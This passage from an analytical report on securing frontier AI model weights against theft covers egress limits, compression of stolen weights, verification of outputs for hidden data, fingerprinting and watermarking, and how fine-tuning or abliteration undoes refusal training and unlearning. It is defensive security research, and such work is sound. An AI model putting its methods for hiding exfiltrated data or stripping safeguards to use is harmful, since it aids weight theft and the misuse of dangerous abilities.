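| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The researchers describe this as 16 times smaller, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times. The repair training used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training data. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

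The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters might shrink by a factor of 160. That figure is much weaker evidence, because it is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested what the compressed model could do. It is also unknown whether any of these results hold for a model with a trillion parameters, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor guide to whether a compressed copy keeps a dangerous ability.

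The developer in the running example already stores its weights at 8 bits per parameter, so a thief gains less by compressing them. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the file shrinks to 144 gigabytes, about a seventh of its original size. Sending that at 1 megabit a second takes 13 days, and the thief succeeds about half the time if *p* is 5 percent. The 74 percent in the earlier table is pessimistic because it assumes a file 16 times smaller, which would have half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the level at which the small Qwen model lost 8 points. But 50 percent is still far above the 0.9 percent that the developer might have expected.

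The researchers also tried to make the theft harder by training the weights further so that they were less compressible. This made a compressed copy 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add at most 14 hours to the 5.8-day theft. Another defence regularly changed the form of the stored weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could undo these changes. They recovered a single layer easily, although relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They preferred a hidden mark that helps to trace a stolen copy, though the mark is useful only after the theft.

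### Is the daily chance of detection constant?

The model treats *p* as fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that it ignores how a thief's activity affects detection. The table shows how much this matters by giving the chance that a thief sends the full terabyte at 1 megabit a second under three assumptions.

| Assumption about detection | Thief succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% a day at any speed | 0.9% |
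| 5% a day at 10 megabits a second, falling in proportion to speed | 63% |
| Equally likely to be 10% a day or to have failed completely | 50% |

On the second assumption, the egress limit achieves almost nothing. The theft takes ten times as long, but the thief is only a tenth as likely to be caught each day, so the total risk of being caught stays about the same. This could happen if the security team relies on alarms triggered by traffic volume. If the team also looks for signs that don't depend on speed, such as unfamiliar programs on a server or logins at odd hours, a slower theft gives it more chances to find one. A developer with an egress limit therefore needs at least one detection method that works as well against a slow thief as against a fast one.

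Under the third assumption, the chance of detection also averages 5 percent a day. But if the monitoring has failed, perhaps because the intruder switched it off, extra time doesn't make detection more likely. An analyst who is unsure whether the monitoring works should calculate both cases and average the results, because putting the average *p* into the formula makes the barrier look much stronger than it is.

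The chance of stopping the theft also depends on the day of the week. At 10 megabits a second, the 144-gigabyte copy takes 32 hours, so a thief who starts on Friday evening can finish before Sunday morning. If nobody reads alerts at weekends, the chance of stopping the theft then is close to zero unless the system cuts the connection automatically.

If the developer catches a thief on day 60 of a 93-day theft, the thief already has nearly two-thirds of the file. If the thief gets back in by another route, copying the rest takes only 33 days. The developer should therefore add up what may have leaked in earlier incidents when it estimates how long the next theft would take.

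### How low the limit can go

RAND reports that its experts disagree about rate limits. The best argument for the limits is that they work regardless of how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. No other barrier on the left-hand side gives such a simple guarantee against software flaws that the developer doesn't know about.

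The sceptics can reply that a developer with customers can't set the cap low enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, citing RAND, reports that the traffic providers must let through is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 300 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the terabyte in less than four days. RAND also noted that the effective size of the weights is very uncertain, since developers commonly run models at half or a quarter of their original size.

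How much this matters depends on what the model produces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief controls 200,000 of the service's 100 million accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The paper's estimates of daily use give the following times for stealing the weights.

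| What an average user receives each day | Full file | File 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

So the supporters make a good case for capping services that send only text, but the sceptics' objections are reasonable for services that send speech or video. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound. The language model's servers then need to send only text, so they can have a much lower cap.

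The network in the draft SL5 standard serves no customers, so Thiergart and colleagues can ask for a cap on outbound data low enough to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. They assume the model is much larger than the results that need to leave, and require other controls where this isn't true. Researchers can stay under the cap by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what they need, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

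To keep even a 62.5-gigabyte copy from leaving within two years without relying on detection, the developer in the running example would have to cap outgoing data at about 86 megabytes a day. That is enough to send ten pages of text to each of 2,900 people, which might suit a research department but is far too little for a public service. The cap would also make it difficult to train one model across several buildings, because the machines have to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues say this kind of training may prove infeasible under their rules. They tentatively suggest carrying the updates between buildings on storage devices once a day.

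Another way to lower the cap is to compress what the model sends to customers. The best method Rinberg and colleagues tested for compressing text without changing it produced output half as large as an earlier method's. They also propose a system in which the most capable model never sends text. A smaller model outside the protected servers writes the answer, asks the larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises it, so only ten bits have to leave the servers.

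In their tests, the smaller model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems in the easier sets that only stronger models had solved, and 7 to 38 percent of those in the harder sets. These results overstate what the ten bits contribute. On the easier sets, the smaller model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from checking its work. The larger model also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't have in normal use. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended writing. Rinberg and colleagues add that a thief could use the same techniques to get more information out under a given limit.

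### Checking answers for hidden data

An egress limit can't distinguish a customer's answer from a stolen piece of the weights. An intruder who controls the server could hide data in ordinary-looking text and collect it through a customer account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a method that would let an intruder hide very little data this way.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, question and seed can therefore repeat the choices almost exactly. In the proposed scheme, a separate verification server does this for a random sample of past answers and flags tokens that the model should not have produced. The two machines sometimes disagree because chips round numbers slightly differently,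 but in the experiments only about 2 percent of tokens had more than one plausible choice. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only in those choices.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry information without being detected, which would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit for the tested prompts because it counts every token that the check would accept. A real thief would probably manage less on those prompts, but might find others that let more data through.

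The 200-fold figure assumes that the thief could otherwise fill every answer with stolen data. If the thief could hide only about 5 bits in each word, as *Aggressive Compression* assumes, the slowdown would be closer to 50-fold. The rate of false alarms is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as less than 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. For every million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

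The scheme works only under demanding conditions. The verification server must be free of intruders, and the logs must record everything that leaves and resist tampering. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The thief must also have no control over the seed, because choosing among seeds is a way to send information. There must be no other channel for sending information out, such as the timing of the answers. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main servers may also be able to break some of these conditions.

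Checking answers takes less compute than producing them. The verification server reads a finished answer in one pass, which for short texts uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than writing it token by token. The server also doesn't need to check every message. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. One suspicious message may not be enough to convince the security team, and a sample needs 12,460 messages to have the same chance of including at least 100. Some common methods for speeding up a model would require changes to the check and might let the thief hide more data.

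The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which adds another place they could be stolen from. Its egress limit can be much lower than that of the main servers, because it only has to report whether an answer passed. The check doesn't block anything unless the developer holds back answers until they pass or cuts off suspicious accounts. On the diagram, the check is best treated as part of the egress barrier, since it reduces the thief's rate and improves detection. An analyst who drew it as a separate barrier and multiplied the two failure probabilities would count some of the benefit twice.

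### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. They were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to eventually lower its bandwidth limits enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying out the weights before being detected, even after seriously compromising its systems.

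Anthropic also reported that introducing the controls forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible, because a company has to measure its legitimate traffic before it can set a sensible cap.

The announcement doesn't give the cap, the chance of detection or where the limits apply, so an outside analyst can't calculate a failure probability from it. Anthropic employees later co-wrote the papers on inference verification and on compressing answers. The compression paper, from April 2026, calls egress limiting a promising defence. This suggests that people at the company take the approach seriously, but it doesn't show how strict Anthropic's own limits have become.

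### Ways round the limit

A network egress limit does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. At 100 megabytes a second, copying the terabyte to the drive takes under three hours. *Aggressive Compression* excludes insiders who can do this from its model, so its formula should not be used for them. On the insider line, the analyst should credit the egress limit only against engineers who must send the weights over the network, and rely on guards and blocked USB ports for the rest.

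Authorised transfers are another gap, because a developer that sends its weights to a cloud company or a second data centre has to let a complete copy out. If it lifts the cap to do this, a thief who can redirect the transfer gets the whole file at full speed. The developer could keep the cap in place by shipping the weights on encrypted storage devices, but then somebody could steal a device and its key.

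The limit also protects only the copies behind it, so a checkpoint in a training cluster or a copy at a cloud company needs its own limit. Backups are especially hard to protect with a rate limit. *Verifying LLM Inference* describes an attacker who takes an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup service and then needs only the key from the developer's main systems. A typical key is 256 bits long and would leave in less than a thousandth of a second at 1 megabit a second, so the developer has to keep the key inside hardware that never releases it.

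## Detecting, attributing and responding to a completed theft

After a usable copy has been stolen, detecting the theft reduces harm only if someone decides what to do and acts in time. CCPS and the Energy Institute likewise require any barrier that reacts to events to detect, decide and act, and one of the three alone doesn't count as a barrier. The alert, the crisis meeting and the warning to hospitals therefore form one barrier on the diagram, even if three departments run them.

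Suppose the developer in the running example has a 40 percent chance of noticing a theft before anyone misuses the model, a 70 percent chance of then confirming what the thief took, an 80 percent chance of deciding quickly, and a 30 percent chance that its action prevents the harm. The whole chain works with probability

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.067,

or about 7 percent. Perfect detection would raise this only to 17 percent. The figures are invented, but any chain with a weak last step behaves this way. Identifying the thief isn't part of this calculation, because the developer can warn likely victims without knowing who has the model.

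Developers have good reason to plan for a completed theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale. The claim comes from two unnamed people. If they are right, neither company has yet reached the levels RAND designed to stop states.

### How long a theft stays unnoticed

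The best current figures on dwell time, the period between an intruder getting in and the victim finding out, come from Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups.

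In the running example, even the 93-day transfer at 1 megabit a second would finish well before day 122 if the spy started on the first day. But the 122-day median comes from victims in more than 16 industries, and a frontier developer probably watches its network more closely than most of them. On the other hand, the median includes only discovered intrusions, so the true figure for espionage may be longer.

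State operations last longer partly because spies benefit from staying undetected, while criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal the break-in. Spies also hide in places that are harder to monitor. Kutscher describes groups that settle in routers and other network devices, which usually can't run the software that watches ordinary computers. BRICKSTORM, a malicious program used this way, often survives restarts and clean-up efforts, and has stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.

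In 48 percent of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside source. After a theft by a state, that source might well be an intelligence agency. ProtoThema reports that experts who spoke to the Financial Times wanted closer cooperation with the US government, partly because it has classified intelligence about foreign capabilities. A developer should therefore already have staff with the security clearance to receive such a warning.

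### Logs and decoys

Once somebody suspects a theft, the logs are the main way to find out what happened. They can show who opened the weights, which program read them and how much data left the network. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. Since the median espionage intrusion lasts 122 days, at least half of the victims with this policy would discover the intruder after the record of the break-in had been deleted. Kutscher recommends keeping logs much longer and copying those from network devices to central storage. The copies also help if the intruder deletes the originals.

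Logs often show the size of a transfer but not its contents, because thieves encrypt what they send. A transfer of 144 gigabytes, a seventh of the model's size, could hold a damaged but repairable copy of the whole model, as the compression tests showed. Investigators also need to establish which checkpoint the thief took.

Decoy files are another source of evidence. The developer creates a file that looks like the weights but contains useless numbers, and sets an alarm on it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so the alarm produces few false positives. An intruder who can't tell the real file from four decoys, and opens them in random order until finding it, has a one in five chance of avoiding every decoy. An intruder can improve those odds by watching which file the servers load, and an engineer who works with the weights already knows where they are.

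A decoy can also reveal a theft after it has happened. The developer can store a false password next to the weights, and an attempt to use it months later shows that somebody copied the folder. The decoy has to look genuine, and someone has to know what the resulting alert means.

### Recognising a stolen model in use

A developer may also learn of a theft by finding its own model in use, for example behind a cheap chatbot service. It can look for a fingerprint, a trait that identifies the model, or a watermark, a mark the developer added deliberately. How well this works depends mostly on whether the investigator can examine the suspect model's weights or only its answers.

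*SoK* (2025) compares eight fingerprinting methods on models derived from seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two methods that compared weights directly identified 94 and 99 percent of the derived models while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unrelated ones. The four that used only a model's answers to questions identified 23 to 36 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning weakened the question-based methods far more. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.51 and 0.62 after fine-tuning, while direct comparison scored 0.98.

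False alarms matter when there are many suspects. Suppose the developer questions 1,000 services, one of which runs the stolen model. The best questioning method would flag about ten innocent services and have a 36 percent chance of flagging the guilty one, so a flag would be correct only about 3 percent of the time. A flag would therefore justify further investigation but not an accusation.

Comparing weights is harder than checking whether two files match, because a thief can reorder or rescale the numbers without changing the model's answers. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, look for quantities that survive such a disguise. They use two tables of weights, *Q* and *K*, which help determine how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. The disguise replaces them with *PQC* and *PK*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ, where *P* changes the order of the rows, *C* is any reversible transformation,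 and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second makes *C* cancel out:

(*PQC*)(*PK*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = *P*(*QK*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ.

The result is the original product in a different order. The reordering doesn't change its singular values, which measure how much a table of numbers stretches space in each direction, so the developer can compare them with those of its own model.

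Zhang and colleagues see questioning as a way to raise suspicion and weight comparison as the evidence for a court. They assume that a trusted verifier gets temporary access to both models. A court could order a company to give this access, but it has no such power over a foreign intelligence service. If the thief has published the weights, the developer can download them.

Some developers might prefer to plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Test results differ on how long these fingerprints last. In *KinGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning erased one planted fingerprint, Chain&Hash, and made another unreliable. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a success rate close to zero for a method it calls HashChain. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its own fingerprints survived. All three papers introduce a new method and report that it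 holds up well, so the results need confirmation by researchers who aren't promoting a method of their own. Deliberate attempts to remove a fingerprint are also a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning. *SoK* cites work in which deliberate evasion defeated methods that identify a model by questioning it, with little loss of model performance.

Text watermarks make certain words slightly more likely, so that a detector can find the pattern in the model's output. For a stolen model, the pattern has to come from the weights, because the thief chooses the rest of the software. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tests a watermark of this kind, OpenStamp, on 64-token passages from two models with about 7 billion parameters each. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests another, OpenMark, on a model with 8 billion parameters.

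| Watermark | What happened to the model | Share of marked text detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Compression to 8 bits, or removal of 30% of the weights | 86–95% |
| OpenStamp | 500 steps of fine-tuning | 29% on one model, 12% on the other |
| OpenMark | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 43% |
| OpenMark | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 17% |

A low detection rate for single passages is less of a problem if the investigator can collect more text. If passages are independent and the detector catches 11.6 percent of them, 20 passages give a 92 percent chance of at least one detection. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per passage, 20 passages unrelated to the stolen model would produce at least one false alarm 18 percent of the time, so the investigator needs a stricter threshold for the whole collection.

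A forensic watermark can identify which copy the thief took. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a 128-bit message, hidden in the weights, that records the time and place of each copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers recovered the whole message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because a thief who had compressed the model might repair it by training on a billion tokens, as the researchers did, which is more than 800 times as many. They didn't test deliberate removal either. If the mark survives, it could show whether the leak came from the developer's own servers or a cloud company's, but only once somebody has recovered the stolen weights.

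Fingerprints and watermarks can't identify a stolen model if investigators have no access to its weights or outputs. A state can keep both secret by running the model in a closed facility. The developer then has to rely on its own logs or on spies.

### Naming the thief

Attribution, or establishing who was responsible, usually takes months, judging by how long the US government took to publicly name a state after several large attacks.

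| Attack | Attack became public | US government named a state | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | December 2014: North Korea | Under 1 month |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | December 2017: North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018: Russia | 8 months |
| Equifax | September 2017 | February 2020: China | 29 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | April 2021: Russia | 4 months |
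| Microsoft Exchange | March 2021 | July 2021: China | 4 months |

The government eventually named someone in all of these famous cases, so the typical wait after a less visible theft could be longer. Officials may also know who was responsible before they say so publicly. Public attributions tend to become more confident over time. In January 2021 American agencies called the SolarWinds attack "likely Russian in origin", and by April the White House expressed high confidence in that attribution. A "likely" attribution may be enough for a government to warn potential victims, but not for a court.

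In a criminal theft, the group that breaks in may not be the one that ends up with the weights, so identifying that group may not locate the stolen copy. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The main value of punishing a thief is to discourage future thefts, because punishment doesn't bring the weights back. Deterrence therefore belongs on the left of the diagram, where it lowers the rate *R* of attempted thefts. The best-known evidence that it can work comes from 2014, when the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' secrets. In September 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal such secrets for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, starting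 in mid-2014, before the agreement. The indictments may have caused the fall, but China was also reorganising its military, and the remaining spies may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Evidence about deterrence from AI companies is less encouraging. The distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba began about two months after Anthropic publicly accused three other Chinese companies of distillation. This shows only that naming some companies did not deter another. In the Ding case, the United States sanctioned the connected Chinese entities about three and a half years after his uploads ended. An analyst could reasonably give deterrence some credit against companies that need access to American customers or chips, and very little against an intelligence agency that expects to remain anonymous.

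### What a response can achieve

The developer's most obvious response is to close the route the thief used. This does nothing about the stolen copy, but it can keep the thief from taking the next model or a better checkpoint. An intruder who has several ways in will notice when one closes, so investigators sometimes watch for a few days to find the others, then close them all at once. Waiting is easier to justify when the weights have already been stolen, provided that the developer first moves its newer models out of the intruder's reach.

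Warning governments and likely targets probably does more to reduce harm. A useful warning describes what the stolen model can do, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, so that defenders know what to fix first. The developer still has the model and can use it to help defenders, but should arrange suitable access for them in advance so that the model's safeguards don't block them the way safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

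Deciding whether to warn may take longer than writing the warning. Lawyers worry about liability, managers about customers, and investigators about alerting the thief. A developer can speed up the decision by agreeing beforehand what evidence is sufficient and giving a named person authority to send the warning. It can then rehearse and time the decision so that the analyst doesn't have to guess the delay.

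Police can seize the thief's servers if they are in a country that cooperates. A seizure may interrupt a criminal group and recover a copy of the weights for analysis, but it doesn't prove that no other copy exists. Similarly, after LLaMA leaked online, Meta sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate. Removing a file from the main download sites still makes it harder to find, which may put off casual users.

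### Reporting duties and deadlines

Laws can force the decision to tell somebody, although they differ on whether a theft counts before it hurts anyone.

| Rules | When they cover a theft of weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The theft meets the act's definition of a safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
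| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement |

California's SB 53 leaves a large gap in this diagram because theft alone doesn't trigger its duty to report. If a state steals the weights and uses them quietly, nobody may be injured for years. The EU code covers the top event better. Companies sign it voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's legislature originally listed theft of weights among the incidents to report if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, so a developer should have its lawyers check whether the final definition covers a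 theft that has not yet injured anyone.

All these reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers or confirms an incident. If a theft goes unnoticed for 122 days and the developer reports it 5 days later, the report arrives on day 127. Quicker detection would therefore help more than a shorter deadline. The report also helps the response only if the office that receives it warns people who can act on it.

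In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) include incident reporting in all three compliance schemes they design for AI developers. They also discuss a voluntary alternative in which government and industry share intelligence, but expect it to improve security only in limited areas. Incident reporting and intelligence sharing complement each other after a theft. Developers report what they have found to the government, and can learn from shared intelligence about thefts they missed.

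### Ratings for the three consequence lines

The value of each step depends on what the thief does with the copy. The ratings below are judgements for the running example and assume the developer keeps logs for at least two years and has prepared its warnings.

| Step | State uses the model secretly | Criminals or terrorists use it | Somebody publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the theft | Weak: there may be no outward sign | Fair: attacks or a service for sale may expose it | Strong: the file is public |
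| Confirming what was taken | Fair: depends on the logs | Fair: logs, plus questions to any service | Strong: the developer can compare the weights |
| Identifying the thief | Weak to fair: often takes months | Fair: the copy may have changed hands | Fair, but it doesn't remove the copies |
| Responding in time | Weak: mainly helps governments prepare | Fair: warnings and seizures can stop some attacks | Weak at removing copies, fair at warning targets |

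A theft that ends in publication is the easiest to recognise and the hardest to reverse, so the developer should put most of its preparation for that line into fast warnings. The barrier is most likely to work on the criminal line, especially if the group needs time to set up the model and plan an attack. Terrorists who already have a plan would leave less time. On the state line, the analyst should give detection and response a high failure probability unless the developer can show how it would learn of a silent theft and how anyone would then respond.

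## Limits built into the model before release

Unlike detection and response, a limit built into the weights works even if nobody notices the theft, because the stolen copy has the same limit. Developers call a release capability-limited when some dangerous ability is either missing from the model or withheld from most users. A thief gets any ability that was only withheld, so the analyst has to determine which of the two applies.

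| Where the limit sits | Example | What a thief gets | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the weights | A separate program blocks dangerous requests | The full model | None |
| In the weights, added after the main training | The model learns to refuse, or to "forget" a subject | A model whose knowledge is easy to recover | Weak mitigating barrier |
| In the training data | The developer removes texts on a dangerous subject | A model that never learned the subject | Mitigating barrier against thieves who can't retrain the model |
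| In the choice of model | The public gets a weaker model | Depends on which file the thief reaches | Left-hand side: fewer places hold the strongest model |

### Two names for one file

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, and Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

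As long as Anthropic runs the servers, this arrangement lets the company offer vetted customers looser safeguards without training a second model for them.

But Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so anyone who steals Fable's has also stolen Mythos's. The thief would not get the programs that block or redirect requests, the account checks or the monitoring, because these are separate from the weights. A diagram needs only one weights file for both releases, though Engadget's description of Fable as a second model could lead an analyst to draw two, one safer than the other. If the developer in the running example also used the same weights for both releases, with 1,000 servers for the public and 20 for vetted customers, the dangerous ability would be on all 1,020.

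The system card also mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which exists during training and is used by Anthropic in some tests. A developer that keeps such a version should give it its own threat line, because the thief wouldn't have to undo the refusals.

### Refusals and unlearning

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the 8,000 listings on Hugging Face suggest that he isn't exaggerating much.

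Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge itself from a model after the main training. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. It pushes these numbers towards a random pattern for text on the dangerous subject and keeps them as they were for other text. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the numbers for dangerous text towards a direction at right angles to the original one. Either method can make a model fail questions it used to answer.

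The knowledge usually comes back quickly if the thief trains the model a little more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such fine-tuning undoes existing methods within several hundred steps or fewer, where each step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. The text doesn't have to be dangerous. In the paper's own tests, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles rapidly undid circuit breaking, one of these methods. Unlearning probably changes the model only superficially and leaves most of the knowledge intact.

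In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates a thief's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported progress with this method after testing it against 26 simulated attackers in biosecurity and 24 in chemical security and cybersecurity. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The paper also reported that the protection varied when attackers adjusted only a small part of the model or used some settings that the training hadn't covered.

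Later evaluations were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison, citing two other teams who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They also note that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, so resisting a short attack is little evidence that a model would resist a longer one.

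*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested whether recent defences withstand abliteration and another method that needs no training, and concluded that the harmful knowledge was still in the models. *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine attacks on 21 models, describes a crisis in evaluation because researchers choose different attacks and measure success differently. An analyst who reads that a model is tamper-resistant should therefore ask who chose the attacks and how long they ran.

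### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data with text related to biological weapons removed. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a gentler version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents for the final phase and put back about half. That check used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

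The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 percent on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the items that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

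The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by unlearning. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

The absolute numbers are less reassuring, because 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of what the models read in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the thief already has suitable text, and treats this as enough to recover the lost ability. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the models showed substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens, so full recovery might cost more.

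Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to strengthen filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article on farming, for example, could stay in the data without its sentence on infections. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, because its models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a fraction of about one-thirtieth. These fractions measure how much filtering held back learning, not how hard it is to undo. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU.

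Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then measured how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results are for models with about a billion parameters.

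| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and training against them | 2.09 million tokens |

Their method made the attack 20 times longer than filtering alone did, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the model's training data. All the figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies use different models, subjects and definitions of success. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers before it can answer medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, those trained against medicine still did worse on medical questions at the end than those with filtered documents alone.

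Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested biological models, which predict the structure and behaviour of proteins instead of writing text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of this data is public, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to produce it.

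The average also hid large differences between virus families. One family accounted for most of the loss in the largest model, while performance on some others hardly changed. A developer that reports an average for "virology" may therefore have barely reduced the model's ability in some dangerous subjects.

### Useful knowledge, and answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering a model's training data does the most harm to its knowledge of harmless subjects closest to the one removed. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, their model got slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. This eases a common worry that a model without the dangerous knowledge won't recognise a dangerous question. The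 model trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

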